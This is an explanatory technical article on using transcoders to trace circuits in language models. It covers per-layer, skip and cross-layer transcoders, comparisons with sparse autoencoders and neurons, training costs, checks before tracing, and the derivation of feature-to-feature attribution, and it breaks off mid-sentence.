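# Using transcoders to reverse-engineer unknown circuits in language models

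## What transcoders are and what makes a circuit unknown

A transcoder is a neural network trained to imitate a language model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) in a form that people can read. An MLP is a block of artificial neurons found in nearly every layer of a language model. Transcoders are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained model computes its outputs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into source code. Researchers in this field mostly look for circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computation that is responsible for a particular behaviour, or for the activation of a single internal unit.

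Researchers looking for circuits in language models had long gotten stuck at the MLPs. Explaining why, and what transcoders change, requires a rough picture of how these models work.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Such models use an architecture called the transformer, which first looks up each token in a table of embeddings to get a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer in turn adds something to this vector. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. Everything that one layer passes to a later one goes through this stream, which does no processing of its own. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits.

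Each layer does its adding in two steps. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the steps for layer $l$ and token position $t$ are:

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

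The first line adds the outputs of the attention heads, numbered $h$, and the second adds the output of the MLP. The heads have access to every position up to $t$, while the MLP has access only to position $t$, so any information that moves between words moves through attention. The equations also show that the residual stream at any point is a plain sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the sublayers so far. A researcher who wants to know why a late component responded can therefore split its input into the shares that earlier components put there. Nearly everything in the transcoder method rests on this. (Real models also rescale the vector before each sublayer, a step called normalisation, which circuit work usually treats as a constant factor.)

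An attention head has two jobs, and Elhage and colleagues showed that they come apart cleanly. The query-key part, or QK, compares the current position with the positions up to and including it and gives each one a weight. The output-value part, or OV, is a fixed matrix that determines what the head carries over from a position once the weight is set. The head's output at position $t$ is a weighted sum over source positions $s$:

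$$\sum_{s} \text{score}(x_t, x_s)\; W_{OV}\, x_s$$

In the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the QK weights determine how much a head at "of" attends to the position of "Jordan". The OV matrix determines what information the head moves from there, which might be about basketball or about the spelling of the name.

If a researcher records a head's attention weights on a given input and treats them as constants, the rest of the head is linear, so doubling its input doubles its output. Circuit analysis with transcoders uses this simplification. As a result, it can trace what a head moved from a position but can't explain why the head attended to that position.

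This shortcut doesn't work for MLPs. Each neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, passes it through a nonlinear function (often one that replaces negative values with zero), and adds its output direction, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had had much less success understanding them, and called the omission a major weakness of their work.

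### Why readable features do not make a readable MLP

Studying a model's neurons one at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate on several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also gives, is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

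Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) deal with half of this problem. An SAE is a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations at one point, using many hidden units of which only a few may be active at once. These hidden units are its features, and many have a meaning that a person can name. In a made-up example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an SAE might break down the activations on the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" into "personal pronoun", "indirect object" and "playing sports" features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction.

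Training one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output gives a readable description of each, but doesn't explain how the MLP turns one into the other. An SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. For example, suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, P + Q - 1)$, where $P$ and $Q$ are the strengths of two input features. Raising $P$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 when $Q$ is 1, but has no effect when $Q$ is 0. How strongly $P$ drives the neuron therefore depends on what else is in the input. A real MLP combines the outputs of thousands of neurons with this property.

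Dunefsky and colleagues use Polish surnames to illustrate what goes wrong in practice. Suppose a researcher wants to know what causes a certain feature after an MLP to activate. She alters the features before the MLP on one input, a technique called patching, and finds that a feature for Polish surnames matters. Because she measured the MLP's behaviour on only that input, she cannot tell whether a feature for English surnames would have the same effect on another input, or whether the Polish surname feature is sometimes active when the later feature is not. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general result, but it no longer shows what mattered on any one of them. She needs a description of the connection that holds across inputs and that she can still apply to a particular one.

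### What a transcoder does instead

A transcoder has the same design as an SAE and a different target. Where the SAE learns to reproduce its own input, the transcoder receives the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output:

> vector entering the MLP → encoder vectors → a few active features → decoder vectors → approximation of the vector leaving the MLP

A transcoder is much wider than the MLP it approximates, and its training penalises feature activation, so only a small fraction of its features are active on any one token.

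Transcoders make it easier to trace how features affect each other because the nonlinearity is inside each feature. A feature takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies one threshold, and writes one direction back. Only addition happens between an early feature's output and a later feature's input on the same token. The early feature's influence on the later one is therefore its activation on the given input multiplied by a fixed weight that depends only on the two features' vectors. In the surname problem, the fixed weights show which earlier features, Polish or English, could raise or lower the later one, and the activations show which ones did on this input.

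The later feature still activates only if its total input passes a threshold, as with the neuron in the toy example. But there is now one threshold per feature, and a person can name most of the features. This is far better than having thousands of thresholds on neurons that nobody can name.

All of this describes the transcoder, which is a stand-in for the MLP. It reproduces the MLP's outputs imperfectly, and even where the outputs match, it may compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and test the mechanisms they find by perturbing the original model. A circuit read off a transcoder is best treated as a hypothesis about the model until such a test supports it.

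Marks and Mueller (2023), in *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*, briefly tried transcoders under the name "MLP stretchers", at the suggestion of Max Li, but dropped them after decent results. In January 2024 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from the AI company, described similar experiments. The team could not yet tell whether the features were better or worse than those of SAEs, but saw that they would make circuit analysis much easier. Dunefsky and colleagues developed the idea in June 2024, training transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and working out how to trace circuits through them. That October Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, reported first experiments with cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and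 help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A concept that persists through many layers can then appear once in a circuit instead of once per layer. Ameisen and colleagues built a full tracing method on this variant in March 2025 and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the public release of a software library by participants in the company's fellowship programme, and a website, Neuronpedia, where anyone can trace a prompt through small open models such as Gemma-2-2b. According to the announcement, the resulting graphs only "partially" reveal a model's steps.

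### Three things that can be unknown

Dunefsky and colleagues write in their abstract that they use transcoders "to reverse-engineer unknown circuits". "Unknown" can mean at least three things here, and success on circuits that are unknown in one sense is weak evidence that the method would work on circuits that are unknown in another.

**What a feature responds to.** A transcoder has thousands of unlabeled features. Here the researcher starts from one feature and works backwards to whatever activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues mainly use "unknown" in this sense. They picked features at random from the ninth layer of GPT2-small, a small twelve-layer model from 2019, and tried to infer what each one responds to from its connections, without looking at the text that activates it. They call this a blind case study. After writing down a hypothesis, they checked it against that text. This is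 a fair test of the method because the answer was available but hidden from the researchers, though it is easier than a case where the examples show no clear pattern. Knowing what activates a feature also doesn't settle what the model uses it for, which depends on the connections leading out of it.

A circuit can also be unknown because researchers have observed a behaviour but don't know how the model produces it. For example, given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT2-small favours two-digit endings greater than 37. To find out how, a researcher starts from the output on a particular prompt and traces backwards through the features that contributed to it. Ameisen and colleagues work this way for most of their paper. Looking at the text that activates each feature helps to name it, but to test whether it plays its proposed role, the researcher has to suppress it in the original model and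 check that later features and the output change as the circuit predicts. Since the trace describes only one prompt, a claim about the behaviour in general needs further prompts. These two kinds of unknown overlap, because a trace from a familiar behaviour runs through many features that nobody has yet interpreted.

**Researchers may not know which behaviours or mechanisms exist at all.** Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that creators and users were still discovering capabilities in large models, some of them problematic, years after training. If nobody has noticed a capability, researchers have no prompt to trace and no reason to pick one feature over another. They have two other starting points, both rough. One is to study the fixed weights between features without any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found many strong connections between features that never activate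 together, so the raw weights are often harder to interpret than a trace from a single prompt. The other is model diffing, in which a researcher trains one set of features on two models at once and looks for features that belong to only one of them. Lindsey and colleagues saw promise in this method, but called their results very preliminary and could not make sense of many of the features it produced.

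The standard of evidence is also higher when it is unclear whether the model has the behaviour at all. A cluster of features can suggest a behaviour, but confirming it requires finding inputs on which the model shows that behaviour and explaining how the model produces it. Showing that a model has no hidden mechanism of some kind would require still more evidence, including an account of whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Transcoders have so far contributed least to questions like these, since both the blind case study and the trace from an output start with something a person has already chosen to examine.

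## Choosing the units of analysis and obtaining a transcoder

A researcher who has picked a feature or a behaviour to explain must next decide what the nodes of the circuit will be. She has five main options:

| Unit | Input | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | one MLP's input | none, since it is part of the model |
| SAE feature | activations at one point | the same activations |
| Per-layer transcoder feature | one MLP's input | that MLP's output |
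| Skip transcoder feature | one MLP's input | that MLP's output, with help from an added linear path |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature | the residual stream at one layer | the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones |

Neurons are part of the model, so they need no training and introduce no approximation error. The other four kinds of unit need training, and none reproduces its target exactly, but their features are easier for people to name. Researchers have been measuring this tradeoff since 2024, and a comparison from October 2026 is much less favourable to transcoders than the early ones were.

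### The per-layer transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues used the simplest design, which handles one MLP at a time. Given the vector $x$ that enters the MLP, the transcoder computes:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is one feature's encoder vector. To compute the feature's activation, the transcoder takes the dot product of that row with $x$, adds the feature's entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's decoder vector. The output is the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. These transcoders had 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or 24,576 features per layer for GPT2-small.

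Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \left\| \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \right\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \left\| z(x) \right\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of all the feature activations. The constant $\lambda_1$ sets the balance between them. Raising it makes fewer features activate on each token but also makes the output less accurate.

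Researchers want to limit L0, the number of active features, but gradient-based training can't reduce it directly because a count changes in jumps. A workable substitute is to penalize L1, the sum of the activations' absolute values. This penalizes an activation of 10 ten times as much as an activation of 1, so training weakens the features that should be active as well as switching off the others.

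Accuracy and sparsity trade off against each other, so a figure for one means little without the other. The usual test of accuracy is to replace the MLP with the transcoder and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

### Transcoders compared with sparse autoencoders

Dunefsky and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They used 60 million tokens for each run and repeated the training with different values of $\lambda_1$ to get a curve of accuracy against L0. On all three models the transcoders' curve was as good as the SAEs' or better, and the gap seemed to grow with model size. However, they chose the learning rate by searching on transcoders alone and then used it for both, which may have disadvantaged the SAEs. They lacked the computing power for wider searches and acknowledged that better settings might have put the SAEs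 ahead.

They also rated features by hand. They shuffled 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, then read the text that most activated each feature without knowing which kind it was. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference that could easily be chance. The bigger difference was that 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE features seemed to activate on a single token whatever the context, compared with 6 of the 41 interpretable transcoder features. Halfway through a model, a single-token feature adds little to a circuit beyond what the prompt already shows.

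Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, ran a larger comparison, with 8 billion training tokens and a language model as the rater. The rater wrote an explanation of each feature from 40 examples. It then used the explanation to pick out other texts that activate the feature (a detection score), or to judge whether someone had highlighted the right tokens in them (a fuzzing score). These are their results for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features:

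| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing score, 32 active features | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Detection score, 32 active features | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Increase in the model's loss, 32 active features | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Increase in the model's loss, 64 active features | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |

The advantage in interpretability is much clearer here than in the hand rating. But the plain transcoder did more damage to the model's predictions than the SAE did, which conflicts with the 2024 result. (It also did more damage with 64 active features than with 32. More features should help, so some of these differences may come from noise in training.)

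Paulo and colleagues suggest a reason for the poorer fit. With only a few features active, a transcoder applies a linear map of low rank, meaning that its output can vary in only a few directions. The corresponding map in a real MLP has a relatively high rank. Their remedy is the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path straight from input to output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}\left(W_1 x + b_1\right) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

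TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher fixes L0 in advance and needs no sparsity penalty. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ starts at zero, and training fits it to the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. On Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, the skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for the SAE, and its features again scored as more interpretable.

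The drawback for circuit work is that $W_{\text{skip}}$ has no features. An early feature can influence a later one through this matrix, and because the path is linear, a researcher can calculate by how much, but she has no features to explain what the matrix does. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be better for circuits because of their lower error, but they ran no circuit experiments and left interpreting the matrix to later work.

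Two more recent comparisons address the worry that training choices favoured transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model built so that every MLP output is a sparse combination of vectors from a fixed list. An SAE could therefore represent the outputs perfectly, and its task is easier because its input is the vector it has to reproduce. The transcoder still did better on every metric at every sparsity setting. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two methods on an image generator, using identical architectures and training, and found transcoders comparable or modestly better.

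A researcher tracing circuits through MLPs loses little or nothing by choosing a transcoder over an SAE, and gains fixed weights between features. SAEs are still useful for the residual stream itself, where there is no single component for a transcoder to approximate.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Where per-layer transcoders repeat a persistent concept at each layer, a CLT can represent it once. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, the activations of the features at layer $\ell$ are:

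$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at that layer, and JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. This is nearly the same as the encoder of a per-layer transcoder. The decoders are different:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

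The CLT reconstructs the MLP output at layer $\ell$ by adding up contributions from the features of that layer and every earlier one. At layer 3, for example, the estimate is $W_{\text{dec}}^{1 \to 3} a^{1} + W_{\text{dec}}^{2 \to 3} a^{2} + W_{\text{dec}}^{3 \to 3} a^{3}$. Each feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and these decoder vectors can point in different directions.

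The loss is again an error term plus a sparsity penalty, this time summed over all $L$ layers and the $N$ features in each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\| W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The function tanh rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1. If $c$ and the decoder's length are both 1, its value is 0.76 for an activation of 1 and almost exactly 1 for an activation of 10. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of active features than the L1 penalty is, and it does little to shrink activations that are already large. The factor $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all the feature's decoder vectors. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking a feature's activations and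 lengthening its decoders to match, with no change in the output. The constant $c$ sets how soon the curve levels off, and $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\lambda_1$.

Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for their 18-layer model has 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Its L0 is 88 across all layers, so only about five features per layer are active on a typical token. Their CLT for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku has three times as many features (30 million), but its error is nearly twice as high, at 21.7%, with an L0 of 235.

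These errors accumulate. When the team replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the largest CLT, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, because the team tested only on harder tokens, which the original model predicted correctly but with a probability below 80%. Still, even for harder tokens, this is too much disagreement to use the replacement alone, so when researchers trace a prompt, they add an error term for the part of the MLP outputs that the CLT misses.

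CLTs beat per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features on all of the team's measures of reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, and gave shorter and more complete graphs. But a CLT needs more compute for the same number of features because it has far more decoder vectors (about nine times as many in an 18-layer model). When the team compared them at equal compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about the same on others. A CLT feature can also write directly to a much later layer even where the original model took several steps to get there, which makes the circuit simpler to read but possibly unlike the model's own.

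### The case for using neurons

A neuron has the same parts as a transcoder feature, but many neurons are polysemantic. Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons as a baseline, setting those below an activation threshold to zero, and found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers haven't tested neurons well enough as units of analysis. Much earlier work used the entries of the MLP's output vector as its "neurons", but these are already mixtures of the hidden units, combined by a matrix. Arora and colleagues used the hidden units themselves and found circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a different method to measure each neuron's importance, RelP, which runs a single backward pass through a copy of the model in which the nonlinear steps are frozen at their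 values on the prompt.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activation. With about 200 neurons kept, the model retained nearly all of its preference for the right verb. When they instead set only those 200 to their averages, the preference nearly disappeared. Circuits made from SAE features needed about as many units.

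This is good evidence that a neuron circuit can be small, though the sentences were short and built from templates, and the comparison was with SAEs, not transcoders. It is weaker evidence that such a circuit is readable. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method returned 257 neurons, from which they hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's answer in line with each group's supposed role. But the groups matched those Anthropic had already found with a CLT, so the researchers knew what to look for. Picking 23 neurons out of 257 would be much harder in a circuit that nobody had mapped. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large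 for a person to interpret easily, but argue that "it seems prudent to exhaust the neuron basis first".

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open per-layer transcoders for models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many of the features are near copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 (identical directions score 1). Neuron features are a minority of the features in a transcoder, but they activate often. They are much rarer in early layers, but in later layers they account for over half of all feature activations. They also make up at least 40% of the nodes in traced circuits for all but one of the transcoders.

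The features that don't match a neuron came out badly in several tests, most of them on one layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3:

- **Retraining.** Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. At a width of a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run. At most widths, the majority of the matched features were neuron features.
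- **Local behaviour.** They compared how small changes in the input alter the output of the MLP and of the transcoder. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and all its other features together scored about 0.05.
- **Effect on predictions.** They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and passed the result through a trained linear map. This disturbed the model's output probabilities less than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to make no difference to the model's behaviour.

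The remaining features may still be meaningful, since two training runs might divide one real concept in different ways, and a strict matching rule would then count both versions as unstable. In the test of predictions, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly on the measure they later reported, which gives the neurons an advantage over any transcoder trained only to reconstruct. They also note that they tested only small changes to the input, not full interventions, and that one common type of transcoder has many stable features that match no neuron.

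Transcoder features also represented some concepts that individual neurons did not. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons are about as interpretable as transcoder features at their highest activations, but become harder to interpret at lower ones. In a prompt asking for a translation of the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each also had unrelated meanings, while the transcoder combined neurons into features for "red" alone.

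For unknown circuits, it makes sense to use both neurons and transcoder features. In later layers, a transcoder often works as a set of cleaner labels for neurons, and a researcher can check a feature against the neuron it copies. In early layers, and for very specific concepts, the transcoder offers features that no single neuron provides, but there is less reason to assume the model uses them. Results for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are preliminary, but in the two that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, the features that wrote most to later layers were the least like neurons.

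### What is available and what it costs

Most researchers don't need to train their own transcoders. The circuit-tracer library, which Anthropic's fellows released in 2025, takes an existing set of transcoders, calculates the attribution graph for a prompt, prunes it and runs interventions. It works with both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, so the main decision is which set to load.

The broadest set of transcoders is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December for its Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe skip transcoders for every layer of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as well as models that span several layers, including cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). According to Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page, which covers the 4-billion-parameter chat model, the transcoders with the most choice of width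 and L0 exist for only four layers. A full trace needs a transcoder at every layer, so it has to use either the collection with fewer options or the CLTs. Neuronpedia is adding circuit tracing for the new sets, according to its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) page.

Open transcoders also exist for other model families. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a set with 163,840 features per transcoder for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. Quality varies, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the transcoders they tested for Qwen 3 4B as weak.

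A researcher whose model has no published set will have to train one. For CLTs, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, provide a library that covers training, automatic descriptions of features and graphs. They trained a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, and believe theirs is the first open software to do this for a language model of that size. Costs rise quickly with the size of the model:

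| Model and transcoder | Training tokens | Computing time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, one layer | 60 million | about 30 minutes on one A100 | Dunefsky and colleagues |
| Pythia-1.4B, one layer | 60 million | about 3.5 hours on one A100 | Dunefsky and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CLT with 1 million features | 300 million | 136 H100-hours | Draye and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B, CLT with 2 million features | 1 billion | about 210 H100-hours (estimate) | Ameisen and colleagues |
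| Gemma 2 9B, CLT with 5 million features | 3 billion | about 3,844 H100-hours (estimate) | Ameisen and colleagues |

These figures are for one successful run, but Dunefsky and colleagues made about 200 trial runs to find good settings for their GPT2-small transcoders. Training a CLT goes faster if the model's activations are already on disk, but storing them can take a lot of space. For Llama 3.2 1B they took up about 20 terabytes, which Draye and colleagues compressed to about 4. Their CLTs explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, less than Anthropic's best CLT explains for its 18-layer model.

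Anyone training a transcoder also has to choose its width. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against an expansion factor below four. They say this in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small MLPs.

### Checks before tracing

Published error figures are averages over large amounts of text, so a transcoder with a good average can still fail on the prompt a researcher cares about. A few checks on that prompt take much less time than interpreting a graph.

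A researcher choosing a transcoder should first consider its training data. Ameisen and colleagues trained their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku on a mixture of general text and the data used to finetune the model. A transcoder trained only on web pages may do poorly on a conversation, and unusual inputs are hard for any transcoder. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, even the Haiku CLT failed to account for most of what the model computed at the scrambled words.

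Next, the researcher can run her own prompts and calculate the reconstruction error and L0 separately for each layer and token. A low average error can hide a large error on the tokens that matter most, where the model has to work something out. An L0 far above the published figure is another sign that the input is unlike the transcoder's training data.

She can then put the transcoders into the model, first one layer at a time and then all together, and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. For "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", she would compare the probability of endings above 37 with that of the rest, before and after the swap. This is more informative than the average loss, which might barely change even if the model lost this ability. If the behaviour fails when she replaces a layer, the circuit will be least reliable there.

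She can save the last checks, on individual features, for the few that turn out to matter. She can look at examples from each feature's whole range of activation, since a feature that looks clear at its peak may respond to other things when it activates more weakly. She can also find the neuron closest to it. If the two nearly match, she can repeat the analysis on the neuron itself, which involves no approximation. If they don't, she can look for the same feature in a transcoder trained from a different random seed or, if nobody has published one, in a transcoder of another width for the same layer. A feature that appears in only one transcoder may still be real, but she should want stronger evidence from interventions on the original model before including it in the circuit.

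## Calculating how one feature drives another

Once a researcher has transcoders that perform acceptably on her prompt, she can calculate how much any active feature contributes to any later one. For a single pair, this takes one run of the model and a little multiplication. Dunefsky and colleagues derived the calculation for per-layer transcoders, and Ameisen and colleagues use essentially the same logic for cross-layer ones.

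### Deriving the formula

Suppose feature $i'$ of the transcoder at layer $l'$ is active on token $t$, and the researcher wants to know why. The feature's value before ReLU, called its pre-activation, is:

$$h = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l',t)} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')} + b_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}$$

Here $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder vector, $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the residual stream just before the MLP, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's bias, a constant. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when the vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposing directions.

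The residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding $e_t$ and everything that earlier components have added:

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l',t)} = e_t + \sum_{l<l'} \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right) + \sum_{l \le l'} \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}$$

(The attention sum includes layer $l'$ itself, because attention comes before the MLP in each layer.)

Because the dot product distributes over sums, each component's share of $h$ is the dot product of $f_{\text{enc}}$ with that component's output. For the MLP at an earlier layer $l$, the share is $f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')} \cdot \text{MLP}^{(l)}(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)})$.

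That is one number for a whole MLP, which isn't very informative. But if the researcher substitutes the transcoder's output for the MLP's, the share splits again into one term per feature, each with a decoder vector $f_{\text{dec}}$ and an activation $z$. The contribution of feature $i$ at layer $l$ is:

$$z^{(l,i)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right) \times \left(f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\right)$$

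In this attribution formula, the activation $z$ depends on the prompt. The term in brackets is the virtual weight between the two features, which is the same on every prompt because the decoder and encoder vectors are fixed after training. If the residual stream had only two dimensions, a decoder vector of (1, 2) and an encoder vector of (0.5, 0.5) would give a virtual weight of 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5.

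Multiplying the later feature's encoder vector by the transpose of an earlier transcoder's decoder matrix gives the virtual weights from all of that transcoder's features at once. Dunefsky and colleagues call the result a pullback. In GPT2-small, it has 24,576 numbers for each earlier layer. A full table of the weights between two layers would have about 600 million entries, so it makes sense to calculate the weights only for features that come up in a trace.

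The derivation makes two approximations. First, it substitutes the transcoder for the MLP, which ignores the transcoder's errors. Second, it divides up the feature's pre-activation without the bias, although the researcher wants to explain the activation. Dunefsky and colleagues argue that if the feature is active, ReLU has left its value unchanged, and they assume that the bias is not what made it active. This assumption seems reasonable for their purpose because the bias is constant and so can't explain why a feature activates on one token and not on another, though it does affect how much input it takes to activate the feature.

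The formula also counts only direct contributions. If an early feature activates an intermediate feature that activates the target, the researcher has to trace those two connections separately.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Four earlier features have virtual weights to a later feature, whose bias is -0.5, and nothing else contributes to it:

| Earlier feature | Activation | Virtual weight | Contribution |
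|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.5 | -0.8 | -0.4 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.9. Adding the bias gives 2.4, which is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the later feature activates at 2.4.

Feature A explains nearly all of this. C is the most active feature on the prompt but contributes little, because its decoder vector is almost perpendicular to the later feature's encoder vector. D has by far the strongest connection but contributes nothing, because its activation here is zero. On another prompt where D had an activation of 1.0, it would contribute 4.0, more than A, B and C together do here.

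A contribution is a share of the later feature's pre-activation, so it can differ from the effect of removing the earlier feature. Without A, the pre-activation would be -0.6, which ReLU would turn into zero. The later feature's activation would fall by 2.4, although A's contribution was 3.0. The gap can be much larger when the later feature is only just above its threshold.

D's case raises the question of how well virtual weights predict which features matter in practice. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, a forum post that preceded their paper, checked this on two examples from GPT2-small. They ranked the features of an earlier transcoder by their virtual weight to one later feature, ranked them again by their average contribution over a dataset, and counted how many features appeared near the top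 of both lists:

| Connection | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer to a feature in the sixth | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| Third layer to a feature in the ninth | 30% | 25% | 14% |

With thousands of features, even 14% is far more than chance would produce. Still, most of the features with the strongest weights in the second example were not among the top contributors. The post calls virtual weights a decent estimator, which seems generous for that example, though two examples are too few to say which is more typical. Some strong weights may be interference, a by-product of superposition that *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats as a central obstacle to reading circuits from weights alone. A researcher can use virtual weights to list candidate features, but she needs activations to find out which of them contributed.

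### Why this doesn't work on a real MLP

A researcher with SAE features on both sides of an MLP could try something similar. A standard way to estimate an input's contribution to an output is to multiply the input by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. For an SAE feature $i$ before the MLP and a feature with encoder vector $f'$ after it, this gives:

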